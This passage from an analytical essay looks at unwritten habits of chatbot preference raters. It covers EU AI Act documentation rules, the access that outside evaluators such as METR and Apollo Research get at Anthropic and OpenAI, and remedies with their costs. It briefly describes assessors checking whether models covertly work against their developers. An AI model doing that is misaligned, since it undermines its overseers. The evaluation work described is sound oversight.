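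This critique defends disagreement, however, and a convention is a form of agreement. If most raters in a pool share a habit and the employer penalizes the rest, the convention is the forced consensus that Munir and colleagues criticize. Their argument therefore counts against conventions of that kind, and it best supports a habit shared by raters with relevant experience whom a larger group would outvote. The review covers all kinds of labeling and groups papers by theme, so it can't show how often chatbot developers discard good judgments.

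The developer's case for overriding raters rests partly on its ownership of the model. Coyne argues that companies have an interest in their reputation, and perhaps in free speech, that gives them a say in how their models talk to users. Another argument is that if the developer makes the decisions, it clearly answers for the results, whereas deferring to raters spreads responsibility so widely that it may be hard to hold anyone to account. But, as Coyne also acknowledges, a few people at a company then decide matters that affect everyone.

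For most conventions that tracing is likely to uncover, such as a liking for bulleted lists, the developer's case seems stronger. Bulleted lists don't affect anyone's rights, and the habit may only reflect haste. The doctor habit is a harder case. The developer could ask the raters why they preferred those answers and ask clinicians whether the advice helps. It should then write a clause adopting or rejecting the habit. Fleisig and colleagues recommend making such choices explicit because people can dispute a decision more easily once they can read it.

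### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act (2024) mentions labeling directly, but only for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Article 10 requires providers to manage data preparation properly, including annotation and labeling. Annex IV requires their technical documentation to cover "labelling procedures" where relevant. Providers prepare this documentation for regulators, and the Act doesn't require them to publish it. A 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

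An ordinary chatbot usually isn't a high-risk system, but its developer has other duties as the provider of a general-purpose model, which have applied since August 2, 2025. Annex XI requires the provider to document its training methods, its main design choices, what the model is designed to optimize for, the data's sources, and how it selected and filtered the data. Rater guidelines could arguably fall under several of these headings, but the annex doesn't name labeling procedures as Annex IV does. Regulators can request this documentation, while the public gets only a summary of the content used for training. According to the Act's introductory text, the summary should be broad rather than technically detailed, for example by listing the main data collections. A developer could list a preference dataset there without describing the raters or their instructions.

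Even the stricter rules for high-risk systems would probably miss most conventions. A provider that accurately describes its written labeling procedure has documented it without recording the raters' unwritten habits. Article 10 also requires providers to examine their data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to discrimination. That might uncover a habit of marking down answers in a regional dialect, but could easily miss a habit of rewarding confident answers.

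### What outside assessors can see

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving outside organizations more access to their internal work. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed that outside evaluators assess "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). That scope would include rater data.

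Anthropic's main partner is METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Six METR researchers have company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require redactions in certain categories. With this access, METR could probably ask to see preference data, although its job is to assess risk, not to explain why Claude prefers one style of answer.

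The public might not learn what an outside evaluator found. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists training information among the material too commercially sensitive to publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. That assessment did not concern raters, but companies regard preference data as a competitive advantage and might well ask for similar redactions in one that did. Gyges also doubts that METR is independent enough to act as a check, because some of its staff have close social ties to AI companies and Anthropic can withdraw its access.

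OpenAI's program is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR and three other assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. OpenAI's list of what assessors may receive, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, includes "training and evaluation data", but each organization gets only what its own assessment needs:

| Assessor | Subject | How close it comes to rater data |
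|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Sees selected training data, partly to check whether training rewarded such behavior |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Studies the inside of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and monitoring | Sees model outputs and monitoring records from that run |
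| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behavior | Sees selected tests and transcripts of earlier training runs |

Apollo Research could come across rater labels if they had rewarded deception, but it would have no reason to look for a model's habit of recommending doctors. Goodfire has the most relevant experience, since its researchers traced harmful compliance in OLMo 2 to particular preference pairs. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the pilot's six weeks of access are not comparable to an employee's. The pilot's terms don't mention raters, their guidelines or the vendors that employ them.

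Limits on conversation may matter as much as limits on data, because conventions often spread by word of mouth. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working at OpenAI for four months under rules that limited their access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the six must inform OpenAI before any substantive discussion with employees who contact them without its advance approval. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Even full access to OpenAI's Slack might not reveal the conventions, since raters often work for outside vendors and may talk in channels that OpenAI's staff rarely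 read.

Some assessors could probably examine rater data if they asked for it and the company agreed, but none of the announced projects is designed to do this.

### Remedies and their costs

Developers could make unwritten conventions much easier to find without waiting for new laws. The audit cost below uses Lambert's estimate of $1 to $10 per human comparison, and the time estimate for clause records comes from the small experiment by Ruggeri and colleagues.

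| Remedy | Main cost | What it would reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording the guideline version with each label | Almost nothing | Whether a label came before or after a rule | Habits that form while the rules stay the same |
| Logging raters' questions and the answers | Staff time, and care with workers' privacy | Rulings that never reached the guidelines | Habits that nobody asked about |
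| Recording the clause behind each label | About 2.5 times as much labeling time | Choices with no written support | Clauses that raters cite carelessly or after the fact |
| Publishing the instructions | Loss of commercial secrecy | Gaps in the rules, and conflicts with the public specification | Whatever raters do beyond the text |
| Outside audits of labels | $1,000 to $10,000 per 1,000 new comparisons, plus secure access | Differences between the pool and outsiders using the same rules | Habits that both groups share |

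Recording the version of the instructions with each label is the obvious first step. If instructions change three or four times in a row, as the fact checker in Florida described, a label without a version number can't be matched to the rule the rater had at the time.

After that, logs of raters' questions probably give the most benefit for the effort. Raters see a project's hard cases first, and *The Problems with Proxies* (2024) notes that they are uniquely placed to report problems in a dataset, but that employers have historically not asked for their views. If 50 raters ask within a week whether a diet question calls for a doctor, the guidelines have a gap, and the replies show how someone filled it. A developer that hires through vendors would have to require in its contracts that vendors log these questions and keep the logs after a project ends. Raters also need some protection, because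 they may stop asking questions if managers use the logs to judge them.

Recording the guideline clause behind every label would take about 2.5 times the usual labeling time. A developer could instead do it for a random 5% of comparisons, which would add about 7.5% to the total time. That sample should be large enough to spot a common annotator habit with no written basis, but not to trace a rare behavior to particular labels.

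Publishing instructions would help users most, because they could see which norms the developer had chosen. *Locating Risk* (2025) mentions existing formats for this, including model cards, datasheets and crowdworksheets, which document models and how developers collected their data. Fleisig and colleagues would add how a project selected and filtered its raters, how many items each one labeled and, where possible, every individual label instead of only the majority's choice. Companies can reasonably keep some material private, such as the answers to rater tests, but this doesn't justify hiding the rules. Employers could also exempt the instructions from raters' nondisclosure agreements so raters could point out where practice differs from the text.

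Only an audit of the labels could show outsiders a convention directly. The auditor would run the outsider test on a random sample of preference pairs that the guidelines don't settle. The auditor would need the preference pairs, the original labels and the guidelines, but not the model. Transluce can already request additional access from OpenAI during its pilot, and it has promised to report which requests OpenAI declines.
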